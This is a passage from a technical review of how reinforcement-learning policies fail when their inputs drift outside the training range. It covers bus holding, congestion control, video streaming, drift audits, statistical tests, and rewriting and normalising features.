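| Plain ReLU | −861 | −862 | −939 | −1,134 | −1,267 | −1,416 |
| Older version of the method | −791 | −799 | −878 | −1,025 | −1,196 | −1,428 |
| Stabilised ReLU | −770 | −776 | −827 | −919 | −1,076 | −1,314 |
| Stabilised, arithmetic head | −772 | −778 | −807 | −950 | −1,098 | −1,293 |
| Stabilised tanh | −786 | −824 | −897 | −986 | −1,087 | −1,239 |
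| Stabilised KAN | −756 | −762 | −820 | −971 | −1,121 | −1,335 |

"Stabilised" refers to six changes in training, including more pessimistic value estimates, rescaled rewards and a minimum level of randomness in the actions. Zhang and colleagues made all six changes together and also added a penalty on large weights, so the results can't show which change helped. With ReLU units, the combined changes reduced losses by 11 per cent at normal demand, 19 per cent at ten times normal and 7 per cent at 50 times.

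The package improved performance at every level of demand, but it did little to reduce the decline as demand rose. Between normal demand and 50 times normal, the plain policy's median fell by 555,000 and the stabilised ReLU policy's by 544,000. Most of the benefit at 50 times normal demand was therefore already present at normal demand.

The last four rows differ in the form of the network, mainly in the output head, the part that turns internal features into an action. A KAN, or Kolmogorov–Arnold network, learns a flexible curve for each connection instead of a single weight. The arithmetic head is designed to extrapolate numerically. Its main part computes a weighted sum. Training keeps the weights between −1 and 1 and pushes them towards −1, 0 or 1. A second part adds squared terms.

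The best head varied with demand. The KAN was best at normal and double demand, the arithmetic head at five times normal, the stabilised ReLU policy at 10 and 20 times, and the tanh policy at 50 times. Many of the margins were small. At five times normal demand, for example, the arithmetic head beat the stabilised ReLU policy by 2.4 per cent. With 10 seeds and no significance tests, some of this ranking could be due to chance.

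The spread between seeds is also large. At 20 times normal demand, only two of the 10 arithmetic-head policies scored below −1,200,000, compared with seven of the plain policies. But one of those two scored −1,851,000, the worst of any policy at that demand, while the worst plain policy scored −1,422,000.

Zhang and colleagues also changed demand during the episode. When demand jumped to 50 times normal after the first hour, the plain policy's median was −1,354,000 and the tanh policy's was −1,152,000. Both are better than the results for constant demand at that level, but this doesn't show that the policies handle sudden changes well, because the first hour was easy. On each of three schedules with four to nine changes in demand, the stabilised ReLU policy did best and the arithmetic head came within about 1 per cent of it.

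### What limits an arithmetic head

The arithmetic head computes a weighted sum, so it extrapolates in a straight line, but the whole policy does not. The inputs pass through two layers of leaky ReLU units, which have a small slope where a standard ReLU is flat, before they reach the head. The head's output then passes through a tanh, which can saturate however well the head extrapolates.

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how far a policy's output can stray from a reference rule:

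‖π(x) − π_ref(x)‖ ≤ δ + ε‖d‖ + (L/2)‖d‖²

Here d is the displacement from a training state x₀ to the new state x. At x₀, the two rules differ by at most δ in value and ε in slope, and L limits how fast the difference in slope can grow between x₀ and x. If both rules are linear, L is zero.

For other policies the bound can be very loose. In the worked example, with x₀ = 0, the network matches the right rule exactly at that point, so δ and ε are both zero. The sharp corner at x = 2 rules out any finite L. Rounding it off over a width of 1 gives L = 0.6, and the bound at x = 10 is then 0.3 · 10² = 30. The actual error there is 4.8, and the right action is only −6. The arithmetic policies in the bus experiment also have corners, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. Zhang and colleagues have since designed a smooth version that satisfies the theorem's conditions, but they have not yet reported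 its performance.

### Separating policy error from a harder task

The policy accounts for only part of the fall in score from −861,000 to −1,416,000. With 50 times as many passengers, boarding takes longer, so even an ideal holding policy would presumably score worse. The study includes no policy trained at high demand, which would show what score was achievable there. It also has no constant-action baseline, such as never holding a bus, so it is impossible to tell whether the policies collapsed, meaning that they scored about as badly as a constant or arbitrary action would.

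In the table, the tanh policy's median at 50 times normal demand is 177,000 better than the plain policy's on the same task, so at least that much of the plain policy's loss was avoidable policy error. The plain policy's performance also declines gradually. Its losses barely rose when demand doubled, and rose by 9 per cent at five times normal demand.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of input normalisation, because the policies read features normalised in the same way in every comparison. Fifty times the demand doesn't make every one of the 15 inputs 50 times larger. The line, station and previous action stay within their usual limits, while other inputs, such as delay, depend on how the whole system responds. Zhang and colleagues report that no actions hit the limit at normal demand, but they give no such count for heavier demand, so saturation remains a plausible but unchecked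 cause of the decline.

The added difficulty of starting further away is easier to estimate in a smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where a policy steers a point mass to a target and the penalty is quadratic in the state and the action. If a policy follows a fixed linear rule, starting five times further away makes the penalty 25 times larger. The plain policy scored −168 from normal distances, so it would have scored about −4,200 from five times as far if it had behaved linearly, but it scored −138,000. Some of the excess may reflect the limited force available, because a distant mass needs a stronger push, and the experiment used only three seeds. A version with an arithmetic head and a fitted model of the dynamics did better from the larger distance, scoring −10,000, but it scored −2,916 from normal distances, about 17 times worse than the plain policy.

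The decline was much steeper for a simulated one-legged robot, which Zhang and colleagues trained in still air and tested in wind. A horizontal force equal to the weight of the robot's torso cut the stabilised ReLU policy's median return from 1,008 to 317. The same force cut the arithmetic-head policy's return from 990 to 289, and a force five times as large cut it to 62. Wind changes the dynamics as well as the inputs. A hopping robot also has little time to recover from an error, whereas a badly timed bus can still complete its trip.

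### Congestion control

Congestion control is the task of deciding how fast to send data without overloading the network path. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, compared three controllers trained with reinforcement learning (Orca, Sage and Astraea) with hand-designed algorithms. In one test, repeated 50 times, they ran a single transfer for 300 seconds over an emulated link. Every ten seconds, the link's bandwidth changed to a random value between 1 and 100 megabits per second, and its base delay (the round-trip time on an empty path) changed to a random value between 20 and 200 milliseconds.

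Cubic, a long-established hand-designed algorithm, used the available bandwidth best. Astraea achieved less than half the optimal rate, and Sage did worse. In an example run, Orca's sending rate collapsed when the base delay jumped. When bandwidth became available ten seconds later, Orca did not respond.

Mazilu and colleagues trace much of this failure to a reference value. Orca and Astraea record the lowest delay they have seen and treat anything above it as a sign of congestion. If the data moves to a longer route and the base delay rises from 20 to 100 milliseconds, the controller treats the extra 80 milliseconds as queueing delay. It slows down, as it learned to do when queues build up. But there is no queue, so slowing down does not shorten the delay, and the next reading looks just as congested. The input may be well inside the policy's training range, but it is computed from an outdated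 baseline.

The training environments included step changes in bandwidth but none in base delay, so the controllers faced a new kind of change as well as unfamiliar values. The test therefore cannot separate the two effects. Hand-designed algorithms also have limits. When random packet loss of up to 5 per cent replaced the changes in delay, the sending rates of the hand-designed Cubic and BBRv3 fell sharply, while the three learned controllers did slightly better than before. The average loss was above BBRv3's built-in threshold of 2 per cent.

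Other failures in the same study were partial. Astraea was trained on base delays from 10 to 140 milliseconds, and within that range two transfers shared a link almost equally. When both had delays of 160 to 200 milliseconds, the sharing became less fair, though Astraea still used the link effectively. When only one was outside the range, the sharing remained fair. Orca performed poorly at bandwidths even slightly above those in its training. These results come from chosen scenarios, so worse cases may exist. *CCLab* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons of learned and hand-designed controllers for relying on such scenarios instead of searching systematically for the conditions under which a controller does worst.

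### Video streaming

The clearest case of collapse comes from video streaming. A streaming player downloads a video in chunks of a few seconds and picks a resolution for each. If the resolution is too high for the connection, the buffer of downloaded video runs out and playback stalls. Pensieve is a policy that learns to choose resolutions by reinforcement learning. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compares it with a simple rule based only on how full the buffer is, using six sets of network conditions, two recorded on mobile networks and four synthetic.

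Pensieve beat the buffer rule on all six sets when its training and test conditions came from the same set. In the 30 combinations where the training and test sets differed, it usually lost to the rule. In some of these it did worse than a player that picks every resolution at random, which meets the definition of collapse.

Input scale is only one possible cause of failure. The synthetic sets differ in average connection speed, but most also differ in how speeds vary around that average. Only two of the 30 combinations are certain to involve a change of scale alone. They pair exponential speed distributions with means of 1 and 2, one in each direction.

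The differences were much smaller with real users. *Learning in situ* (2019) reports a randomised experiment in which Pensieve remained usable but did not repeat the advantage its developers had found in simulation and small live tests. The paper also cites a study of 30 million streams at Facebook, where a similar policy slightly improved the bitrate over the company's existing method and made no significant difference to stalls.

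Recent results on satellite connections are worse. In *SafeLink-Agent*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed streaming sessions over measured Starlink links, whose speed and delay change as satellites pass overhead. Learned controllers, including Pensieve, stalled severely in 39 per cent of sessions on average. A safety mechanism that checks the controller's choices during playback cut this to 10 per cent. RobustMPC, a hand-designed controller that plans several chunks ahead, stalled severely in 2.6 per cent of sessions without the mechanism. The paper reports the figures for learned controllers and RobustMPC separately, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Xie and colleagues attribute the stalls to controllers tuned for steadier connections, which keep requesting high resolutions after the link has weakened and so drain the buffer further.

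## Finding inputs that will drift and rewriting them as changes or ratios

Before training begins, an engineer can often tell which inputs will leave the training range. Some quantities nearly always drift, and a simple count on past data identifies many others. Engineers usually fix such an input by rewriting it as a change, a ratio or another quantity with a steadier range.

### Inputs that usually drift

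| Input | Why it drifts | Usual replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price level | Growth and inflation move it, and nothing pulls it back | Log return, or ratio to a recent average |
| Cumulative counter, such as total requests served | It only rises | Increase since the last reading |
| Timestamp | Every future value exceeds every training value | Time of day or week, or time since the last event |
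| Absolute position | The robot or vehicle moves to a new place | Position relative to the target |
| Reading whose sensor or units may change | A new sensor rescales it | Ratio to another reading from the same sensor |
| Heavy-tailed count, such as requests per user | Rare values far exceed anything in the logs | Logarithm of the count |

A policy usually needs only a timestamp's position in a daily or weekly cycle. The trading agent in *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) receives calendar variables as a sine and a cosine, which puts the end of one cycle next to the start of the next.

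Heavy-tailed counts are easier to overlook. Suppose the chance that a user sends more than x requests is 1/x. The 99th percentile is then 100 requests, but one user in 10,000 sends more than 10,000. Taking natural logarithms reduces these two values to 4.6 and 9.2.

Drifting inputs can make up a large share of a model's features. Sarkar (2026), in *Does Regime-Gated Attention Help Stock Return Prediction?*, found that 48 of 95 features in a stock-prediction model were cumulative or expressed in price units. When the features for Nvidia shares were standardised with training statistics, these 48 had a mean absolute z-score of 14.24 in the test period, compared with 0.75 for the stationary features. The value for a standard normal variable is 0.80.

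### Counting readings outside the training range

The basic audit needs only the log of past readings. The engineer splits the log by time, using the earlier part for training and holding out the later part. For each feature, a program finds the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training part and calculates the share of held-out readings that fall outside them. Without drift, this share is about 2 per cent.

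A random split would hide the drift. If the load controller's log has a mean of 100 in one half and 200 in the other, a random split puts values from both halves into each part, and the count is near 2 per cent. Splitting the log where the mean changes gives a count close to 100 per cent.

Suppose 60 per cent of the held-out load readings fall outside the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. If the training loads were normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, those percentiles are 76.7 and 123.3. At least two different changes could put that many readings above 123.3. The mean load may have risen to 126 with the same spread, or it may have stayed at 100 for the first two-fifths of the held-out period and then jumped to 200.

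The engineer can tell the two histories apart by plotting the share by day or by comparing z-scores. The median held-out z-score is 2.6 in the first case and about 8 in the second. In both cases the policy would be extrapolating for most of its decisions, so the engineer should rewrite the feature or find training data that covers the new loads.

Small excesses over 2 per cent mean little, because chance alone would usually put between 11 and 29 of 1,000 independent readings outside the percentiles. Neighbouring readings tend to be similar, which makes the count vary even more. The training part should also span a full seasonal cycle. If it covers only winter, an ordinary summer will look like drift.

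The count can only detect drift that has already happened. Klicks, Vržina and François-Lavet (2026), in *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to trade electricity at Belgian prices from 2007 to 2009 and used 2010 and 2011 for validation. Prices were calmer in the validation years than in training, with a mean of €48 per megawatt-hour against €51 and a 95th percentile of €71 against €105. An audit in 2011 would probably have passed the price feature. But from 2012 to 2025, the 95th percentile was €206 and the lowest price was −€500. Features of the kinds in the table are therefore suspect even when the count is low.

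### What statistical tests add, and where they mislead

A two-sample test compares whole distributions, so it can detect changes inside the training range that the count misses, such as the spread halving. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) presents the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test as the most prominent example for single features. The test plots the share of readings below each value for each sample, then measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves.

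A statistically significant shift in an input may be too small to matter to the policy. With 100,000 independent load readings in each sample, a shift in the mean of about 0.15 requests per second reaches the usual 5 per cent threshold, compared with about 5 requests per second when each sample has 100 readings.

Logged readings are rarely independent, and Chandy, Schifano and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test*, describe ignoring this as a common misuse of the KS test. In a simple model where neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.92, 800 readings carry about as much information about the mean as 33 independent ones. An ordinary KS test treats all 800 as independent, so it too often reports drift that isn't there. Chandy and colleagues correct for this by resampling blocks of consecutive readings, which preserves the dependence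 within each block. Their test compares one series with a family of distributions, not two samples with each other.

The population stability index, another popular measure, sorts readings into bins and compares the share in each. It can give false alarms when samples are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches from a census dataset that did not change. The index signalled drift on all 30 days with 50 rows per batch, on an average of 1.6 days with 200 rows, and on no days with 300. The KS test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size.

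Inputs may also have drifted even when a test detects nothing. Singh found that maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all features jointly, raised few false alarms but missed nearly every shift of 5 to 20 years in the age column. Tests that check each feature separately cannot detect a new combination of familiar values, such as a high load with an empty queue.

Unit-root tests detect a particular kind of drift. A series has a unit root if every shock has some permanent effect on its level, as in a random walk, where each value is the last one plus a random step. Such a series eventually leaves any fixed range. The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test assumes a unit root and checks whether the data contradict it. The KPSS test instead assumes that the series is stationary.

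*Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index* (Verma, General and Ndzonde Fonkou, 2026) applied the ADF test to 2,000 daily values of the index. The p-value was 0.60, so the test did not reject a unit root. A series with this result may drift later even if it looks stable in the held-out period.

Passing an ADF test does not show that an input will stay within its training range. The load controller's original log, which varies around 100, would pass, but the load still doubled later. Rejecting a unit root does not show that the spread is constant either. Verma and colleagues call the test result for daily bond returns "overwhelming" evidence of stationarity, although their own plot shows calm returns in 2018 and 2019, a spike in early 2020 and larger swings in 2022 and 2023. The KPSS test can err in the other direction, rejecting stationarity for series that are stationary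 but whose correlations fade very slowly, as Egger and Linger (2026) point out in *StaFIR*.

### Differences and log returns

The simplest rewrite is the difference between successive readings. If a counter of requests served rises from 5,000,000 to 5,006,000 in a minute, the difference is 6,000, and the same traffic would give the same difference at any other total. The program has to check for resets, because a counter that restarts at zero produces a difference of about minus five million.

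Differences still depend on scale. A 1 per cent rise is 1 unit at a level of 100 and 4 units at a level of 400. For this reason *Assets Forecasting with Feature Engineering and Transformation Methods for LightGBM* (2025) rejects plain differencing for Apple's share price, which grew roughly exponentially. The log return removes the scale:

r = ln(x_t / x_{t−1})

The log return is ln(x_t / x_{t−1}), where x_t is the current reading and x_{t−1} the previous one. A move from 100 to 101 gives ln(1.01) = 0.00995, and so does a move from 400 to 404. Any constant factor cancels, so if a load meter starts reporting double the true load, only the return that spans the change is wrong. Log returns also add up over time, so opposite moves cancel. A rise from 100 to 110 and a fall back to 100 give 0.095 and −0.095, whereas the percentage changes are 10% and −9.1%.

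Trading benchmarks differ on whether to rewrite prices as relative changes. An agent in *Gym4ReaL* (2025) receives the last 60 relative price changes, while one in *FinRL Contests* (2025) receives its account balance and the raw prices of 30 stocks.

The main drawback of log returns is that they discard the input's level. A load controller that receives only log returns gets zero at any steady load, whether 100 or 200. If the load doubles while the number of servers stays the same, the input is 0.69 for one reading and then returns to around zero. Unless the policy has a memory, it cannot detect the overload after that reading.

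Log returns are also unstable near zero. The lowest price in Klicks and colleagues' training data was €0.01, and a rise from there to €50 would give a log return of 8.5. Log returns are undefined for negative prices. A plain difference, divided by a typical spread, is safer for quantities that can approach or cross zero.

Differencing removes the drift in level, but the spread of the returns can still drift, as it did for the bond index. If a policy trains in a calm period, when daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.2 per cent, a return of 1 per cent lies five of those standard deviations from zero.

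### Ratios, recent volatility and relative positions

A ratio to a recent baseline keeps more information about the level than a return does. A common baseline is an exponential moving average, which moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reading. If the fraction is 0.1 and the load jumps from a steady 100 to a steady 200, the ratio of load to baseline is 1.82 at the first new reading, 1.31 at the seventh and 1.05 at the twenty-second. The overload continues but gradually disappears from the input. A slower baseline keeps it visible for longer but also takes longer to adapt to harmless changes.

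Dividing by the quantity that determines the right action is often better. For the load controller, that quantity is server capacity. A load of 100 on a fleet that can handle 125 gives a ratio of 0.8. If users and servers both double, the ratio is still 0.8, and the old action is still right. If only the users double, the ratio rises to 1.6 and stays above 1 for as long as the overload lasts. The policy may still handle the overload badly if training never included a ratio of 1.6, but engineers can create that situation in a simulator without knowing how large the service will become.

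A program can correct for changing volatility by dividing each return by the standard deviation of recent returns. A return of 1 per cent becomes 2 when that standard deviation is 0.5 per cent, and 0.5 when it is 2 per cent. This removes the original size of the move, which matters if trading costs are fixed or if losses depend on the raw return. The denominator also needs a minimum value, or a very quiet period will turn tiny movements into huge inputs.

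Positions work in a similar way. If someone moves a robot's whole workbench by a metre, the coordinates of the gripper and the object both change by a metre, but the distance between them stays the same. A policy given only this distance can't avoid a fixed wall, so it may still need absolute position as an input.

An asset's features can be expressed as ranks relative to other assets in the market. Sarkar ranked each stock feature across all the stocks on each date, which keeps the input within fixed limits. Ranks don't change when every stock falls equally, but Sarkar's model also received features of the whole market, such as index volatility.

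### Dimensionless inputs

In mechanical systems, physics determines which ratios to use. Buckingham's π theorem lets us rewrite any relation among n physical quantities as a relation among n − k dimensionless quantities, where k is the number of independent dimensions, such as mass, length and time, in their units. Two systems with the same dimensionless quantities behave identically apart from scale.

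For a pendulum of mass m and length l under gravity g, the dimensionless angular velocity is ω√(l/g) and the dimensionless torque is τ/(mgl), where ω and τ are the measured values. The angle is already dimensionless. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard, 2025) uses these formulas to adapt an existing policy to a new machine without retraining.

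Suppose the policy was trained on a pendulum of 1 kg and 2 m, and the new pendulum is 2 kg and 8 m. The longer pendulum naturally swings at half the speed, so the program doubles its angular velocity before passing it to the policy. The product mgl is eight times larger, so the program multiplies the policy's torque by eight. If the new pendulum turns at 1 radian per second, the policy receives 2. If the policy returns a torque of 4 newton-metres, the motor applies 32.

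Girard (2023) showed in *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem* that the transfer is exact only if every other dimensionless quantity also matches. A motor limited to 8 newton-metres on the small pendulum corresponds to one limited to 64 on the large one. The episode length and reward weights have to correspond in the same way.

Pascoa and colleagues compared scaled and unscaled versions of the same policy on a simulated pendulum, a real pendulum and a simulated running robot. In the simulated pendulum, mass and length ranged from a tenth to ten times their original values. Scaling preserved the original performance where all the dimensionless quantities matched, and elsewhere the scaled policy generally still outperformed the unscaled one. For the running robot, the formulas used total mass, leg length and gravity, so they could not correct for a change in body length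 alone.

In *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025) trained policies on dimensionless inputs from the start. On a cart that balances a pole, the policy trained this way succeeded over a much wider range of pole masses and lengths than one trained in ordinary units. However, the program has to know the current mass and length. If a robot picks up a load of unknown weight, or a part wears without anyone measuring it, the formulas use the wrong values.

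Dimensionless inputs can also leave the training range. Two pendulums of very different size may produce the same inputs, but a hard push can make either one turn faster, relative to its size, than any pendulum did in training. Pascoa and colleagues cite earlier work that makes staying within the training range a condition for successful transfer.

### Fractional differencing

Between the raw level and its difference lies a compromise called fractional differencing. It subtracts a weighted sum of past readings from the current one:

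y_t = x_t + w₁x_{t−1} + w₂x_{t−2} + …

The weights follow from a single number d, the order of differencing. Starting from w₀ = 1, each weight is

w_k = w_{k−1} · (k − 1 − d) / k

With d = 0 the series is unchanged. With d = 1 the weights on past readings are −1, 0, 0 and so on, which gives the ordinary difference. With d = 0.4 they are −0.4, −0.12, −0.064 and so on, shrinking slowly enough that distant readings still have some influence.

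Suppose the load controller applies fractional differencing with d = 0.4 to the last 100 readings. A steady load of 100 gives an input of 10.6. When the load jumps to 200, the input rises to 110.6, falls to 37 ten readings later, and eventually settles at 21.3. The overload remains visible for dozens of readings. If readings vary independently around their mean, the new resting value is about one training standard deviation above the old one, compared with ten for the raw load.

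The usual way to choose d, proposed by the finance researcher Marcos López de Prado, is to take the smallest value at which the series passes a stationarity test. For the bond index, Verma and colleagues got 0.4. The correlation between one day's value and the next was 0.998 for the raw index, 0.860 after fractional differencing and 0.027 for returns. The fractionally differenced series only just passed, with an ADF p-value of 0.013, which rose to 0.062 when the test allowed for a trend.

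A value of d that passes the ADF test on past data may fail it on later data. Egger and Linger used the test to choose d on rolling windows of daily log prices for a share index, a currency pair, a credit index and Bitcoin. On the held-out data that followed, they could reject a unit root in only 38 per cent of cases. With d fixed at 0.5, they could reject it in every case.

*Application of supervised learning models in the Chinese futures market* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.988 between a price series and its fractionally differenced version at d = 0.3, to show how much memory survives. But a series that follows a drifting price so closely probably drifts too.

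In forecasting, fractional differencing has mainly avoided the harm that full differencing can do. When Egger and Linger forecast market volatility 1 to 80 days ahead, full differencing increased the forecast loss by 6 per cent at one day and 87 per cent at 80 days, compared with the raw series. Volatility tends to return to a typical level, and full differencing removes information about how far it is from that level. With fractional differencing at d = 0.5, the loss stayed within 2 per cent of the raw series at every horizon, and the differences in loss were mostly smaller than their standard errors.

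### Raw and rewritten inputs in trading policies

No trading study from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of a single rewrite on a policy. Klicks and colleagues come closest. Their policy controls a simulated reservoir, pumping water uphill when electricity is cheap and releasing it through a turbine when it is expensive. They changed only the market inputs and kept the learning algorithm, the network's hidden layers and the reward the same. The absolute inputs were the price, its logarithm and the calendar. The relative inputs compared the price with its recent history, using measures such as ratios to moving averages and z-scores over the last day and week. A third group contained forecasts for the next 24 hours.

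The table shows profit as a percentage of what a trader with perfect knowledge of future prices would have earned. For the learned policies, each figure is an average over five seeds. The simple rule buys when the price is low compared with the previous 34 hours and sells when it is high.

| Inputs | Validation, 2010–2011 | Test, 2012–2025 | Median of 39 other markets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute | 78.9 | 28.8 | 5.7 |
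| Relative | 26.7 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Absolute and relative | 81.5 | 49.9 | 39.8 |
| Absolute, relative and forecast | 85.3 | 55.6 | 47.5 |
| Simple rule | 49.7 | 37.4 | 29.2 |

With only absolute inputs, the policy had an excellent validation score but lost nearly two-thirds of it in the test. Part of that loss came from a harder market, since the simple rule's score also fell, by about a quarter. Adding relative inputs raised the test score from 28.8 to 49.9 but raised the validation score by less than three points, so an engineer who looked only at validation would have missed most of the benefit.

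Replacing the absolute inputs with relative ones made the results worse. Klicks and colleagues attribute this to the lost level, because a small price gap in a calm market and a large one in a volatile market can look alike after rescaling. That can't be the whole explanation, because the relative inputs included a score much like the one the simple rule uses, yet the policy earned 41.8 per cent on its own training data, where the rule earned 50.9. The network evidently failed to learn the rule from that score.

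The study therefore supports adding rewritten inputs alongside the level more than removing the level. It can't show which rewrite helped, because the relative group mixes ratios, z-scores and recent calendar patterns, and the combined policies also had more inputs.

Sarkar's stock study offers a weaker comparison, and it tested forecasts rather than policies. On 100 large companies, it made no significant difference to go back to the original 95 features, half of which drifted. But no model in that test predicted returns significantly better than chance, so bad inputs could not have reduced performance much.

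## Normalising with statistics fixed on the training data

Rewritten inputs still differ in units and spread. A ratio of load to capacity may vary between 0.6 and 1, while a queue length runs into the thousands. Most training programs therefore rescale every feature with constants that they compute once on the training data and store with the policy. These fixed statistics help the network learn, but they do little to correct for drift, and for some features they greatly magnify a small change.

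### Three linear scalings

The z-score, (x − μ) / σ, is one common choice. Min–max scaling instead sends the lowest training value to −1 and the highest to 1:

m = 2 · (x − min) / (max − min) − 1

Quantile scaling uses the same formula with the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, q₀₁ and q₉₉, in place of the extremes:

q = 2 · (x − q₀₁) / (q₉₉ − q₀₁) − 1

Standardisation, min–max scaling and quantile scaling respond very differently to an outlier in the training data. Suppose the load controller's log contains 999 ordinary readings between 69 and 131, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and one faulty reading of 10,000. The faulty reading raises the computed standard deviation from 10 to 313, so under standardisation the gap between loads of 90 and 110 shrinks from 2 to 0.064. Under min–max scaling the gap shrinks from 0.65 to 0.004, because the faulty reading becomes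 the maximum. Under quantile scaling it stays at about 0.86, because one reading in a thousand hardly moves the 99th percentile.

*VLA Foundry* (Mercat, Keh et al., 2026) gives this reason for using percentiles when robot data contain outliers. Its framework for training robot models offers the 5th and 95th percentiles as an alternative to the 1st and 99th. However, quantile scaling does not shrink the outlier itself. The faulty reading becomes 425, which is large enough to dominate a training step.

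### A rescaled input is as far out of range as before

All three formulas multiply the reading by one constant and add another. This scales the width of the training range and a new reading's distance from it by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. With training loads from 69 to 131, a load of 200 lies 69 above the top of a range 62 wide, or 1.1 widths. In z-scores, it lies 6.9 above the top of a range 6.2 wide, which is again 1.1 widths.

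An input can be small after rescaling and still lie well outside the training range. Suppose an engineer scales the load by the limits of the data centre, from 0 to 1,000. A load of 200 becomes −0.6, but the training loads only run from −0.86 to −0.74. The network was not trained on any input near −0.6, and the load is still above the top of the training range by 1.1 times that range's width.

A fixed scaling can't bring an out-of-range input back into the training range. The choice of scaling can still affect how a policy behaves on such inputs, as Park and Levine's experiment suggested.

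### Clipping and logarithmic squashing

Clipping does bring the input back inside. It replaces everything beyond a limit L by the limit:

clip(x) = min(max(x, −L), L)

If the program clips z-scores at 3, loads of 130, 200 and 1,000 all become 3, and the policy can't distinguish them. After the service has grown, nearly every reading has a z-score between 6 and 14, so the clipped feature is almost always 3. If load is the only input, the policy almost always takes the same action.

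In the earlier example of a system that grows by 10 per cent per step, clipping the state to the training range would produce the same saturated policy that failed to recover from any state above 12. Clipping ensures that the policy takes an action it learned in training, but that action may be much too weak for the actual state.

Clipping may still work better than letting the network extrapolate, provided the network has learned a sensible action at the limit. This depends on where the limit lies and on whether the program also clips during training. If it clips training readings at the 1st and 99th percentiles, about 1 per cent of them fall at each limit, and the network learns a suitable average action for them. If it clips at three standard deviations, only about one reading in 740 falls at each limit. The tighter limits lose some precision in ordinary conditions, because they erase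 differences among the most extreme 2 per cent of readings. Neither set of limits helps with new combinations of familiar values.

Logarithmic squashing is a gentler alternative. Two common functions are

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + |x|)

arcsinh(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1))

Symlog and arcsinh are both nearly linear around zero and grow like a logarithm for large values. Unlike an ordinary logarithm, they are defined for zero and negative numbers, such as negative electricity prices. Symlog departs from linear sooner, turning 0.5 into 0.41, whereas arcsinh turns it into 0.48.

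The table compares the methods for the load controller, with statistics from the ordinary readings only.

| Scaling | Highest training load, 131 | New load, 200 | Faulty reading, 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z-score | 3.1 | 10 | 990 |
| Min–max | 1 | 3.2 | 319 |
| Quantile | 1.3 | 4.3 | 425 |
| Quantile, clipped at ±1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z-score, then symlog | 1.4 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| z-score, then arcsinh | 1.8 | 3.0 | 7.6 |

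After symlog squashing, a load of 200 is still outside the training range, but by about a third of the range's width instead of 1.1 widths. The policy can still partly tell large loads apart, though much less well than ordinary ones. Raising the load from 10 to 20 changes its symlog value by 0.65, while raising it from 200 to 210 changes it by only 0.05.

The order of the steps matters. If the program takes the logarithm of the raw load before standardising, a load of 200 gets a z-score of 6.9, hardly better than the 10 it gets without the logarithm. The logarithm is almost a straight line between 69 and 131, so standardising undoes most of its compression. Taking logarithms first works well for quantities that already span several orders of magnitude in training, such as requests per user.

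### Features that barely vary in training

Dividing by the standard deviation of the training data is dangerous when that standard deviation is tiny. Suppose the failure rate stayed close to 0.02 throughout training, with a standard deviation of 0.001. If an outage then raises the rate by 0.5, the standardised input rises by 0.5 / 0.001 = 500.

If the failure rate never changed during training, its standard deviation is zero. Many programs add a small guard term, such as 10⁻⁸, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. But if the failure rate later changes by 0.5, the policy receives an input of 0.5 / 10⁻⁸, or 50 million.

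Training does not protect against such an input, because it leaves the weights of a constant feature more or less arbitrary. Even a weight of 0.01 turns an input of 50 million into 500,000, which far exceeds the contributions of load and queue length.

The robot-learning toolkit OpenTau replaces any standard deviation below 10⁻⁸, including exact zero, with 1 (Tensor Auto, *Source code for opentau.policies.normalize*, 2026). Normalisation then effectively only subtracts the mean, so a change of 0.5 remains 0.5. If such a feature moves more than 0.01 from its supposedly constant value, the program logs a warning with the feature's name. The warning lists stale statistics, or a value that an earlier step set to zero, as the most likely causes. Min–max scaling has the same protection when the maximum equals the minimum.

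A standard deviation of 0.001 is far above this guard's threshold, so the outage still produces an input of 500 and the guard logs no warning. A minimum standard deviation for each feature, in that feature's own units, would cover both cases. With a minimum of 0.05 for the failure rate, the outage produces an input of 10, which is still far out of range but no longer large enough to outweigh all the other inputs.

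*Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) includes an example of the problem from a 2017 contest to teach a simulated human skeleton to run. The team of Adam Stelmaszczyk and Piotr Jarosik describes a standard program that normalised each observation with its running mean and standard deviation. Some observations, such as velocities, stayed near zero most of the time and then jumped. Because their early standard deviation was close to zero, normalisation turned the jumps into huge inputs that saturated the network.

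The program didn't scale the strength of a hip muscle, which was meant to be constant, and large raw values could outweigh smaller inputs that mattered more. A bug in the simulator also gave this strength a different first value, so the program computed an arbitrary mean and deviation for it. The team switched off the automatic scaling, ran the model repeatedly, plotted the mean and deviation of every observation, and corrected by hand any with a mean far from 0 or a deviation far from 1. Their best run covered 18.63 metres, but they made several other changes too, so the result doesn't show how much the manual scaling contributed.

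### Statistics stored with a robot model

Fixed statistics matter most visibly in large robot models, which take camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, and return movements. These models usually scale their outputs as well as their numerical inputs. The network learns to predict a normalised action n, typically between −1 and 1, and a program converts it to a physical one by reversing the scaling:

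a = q₀₁ + (n + 1)/2 · (q₉₉ − q₀₁)

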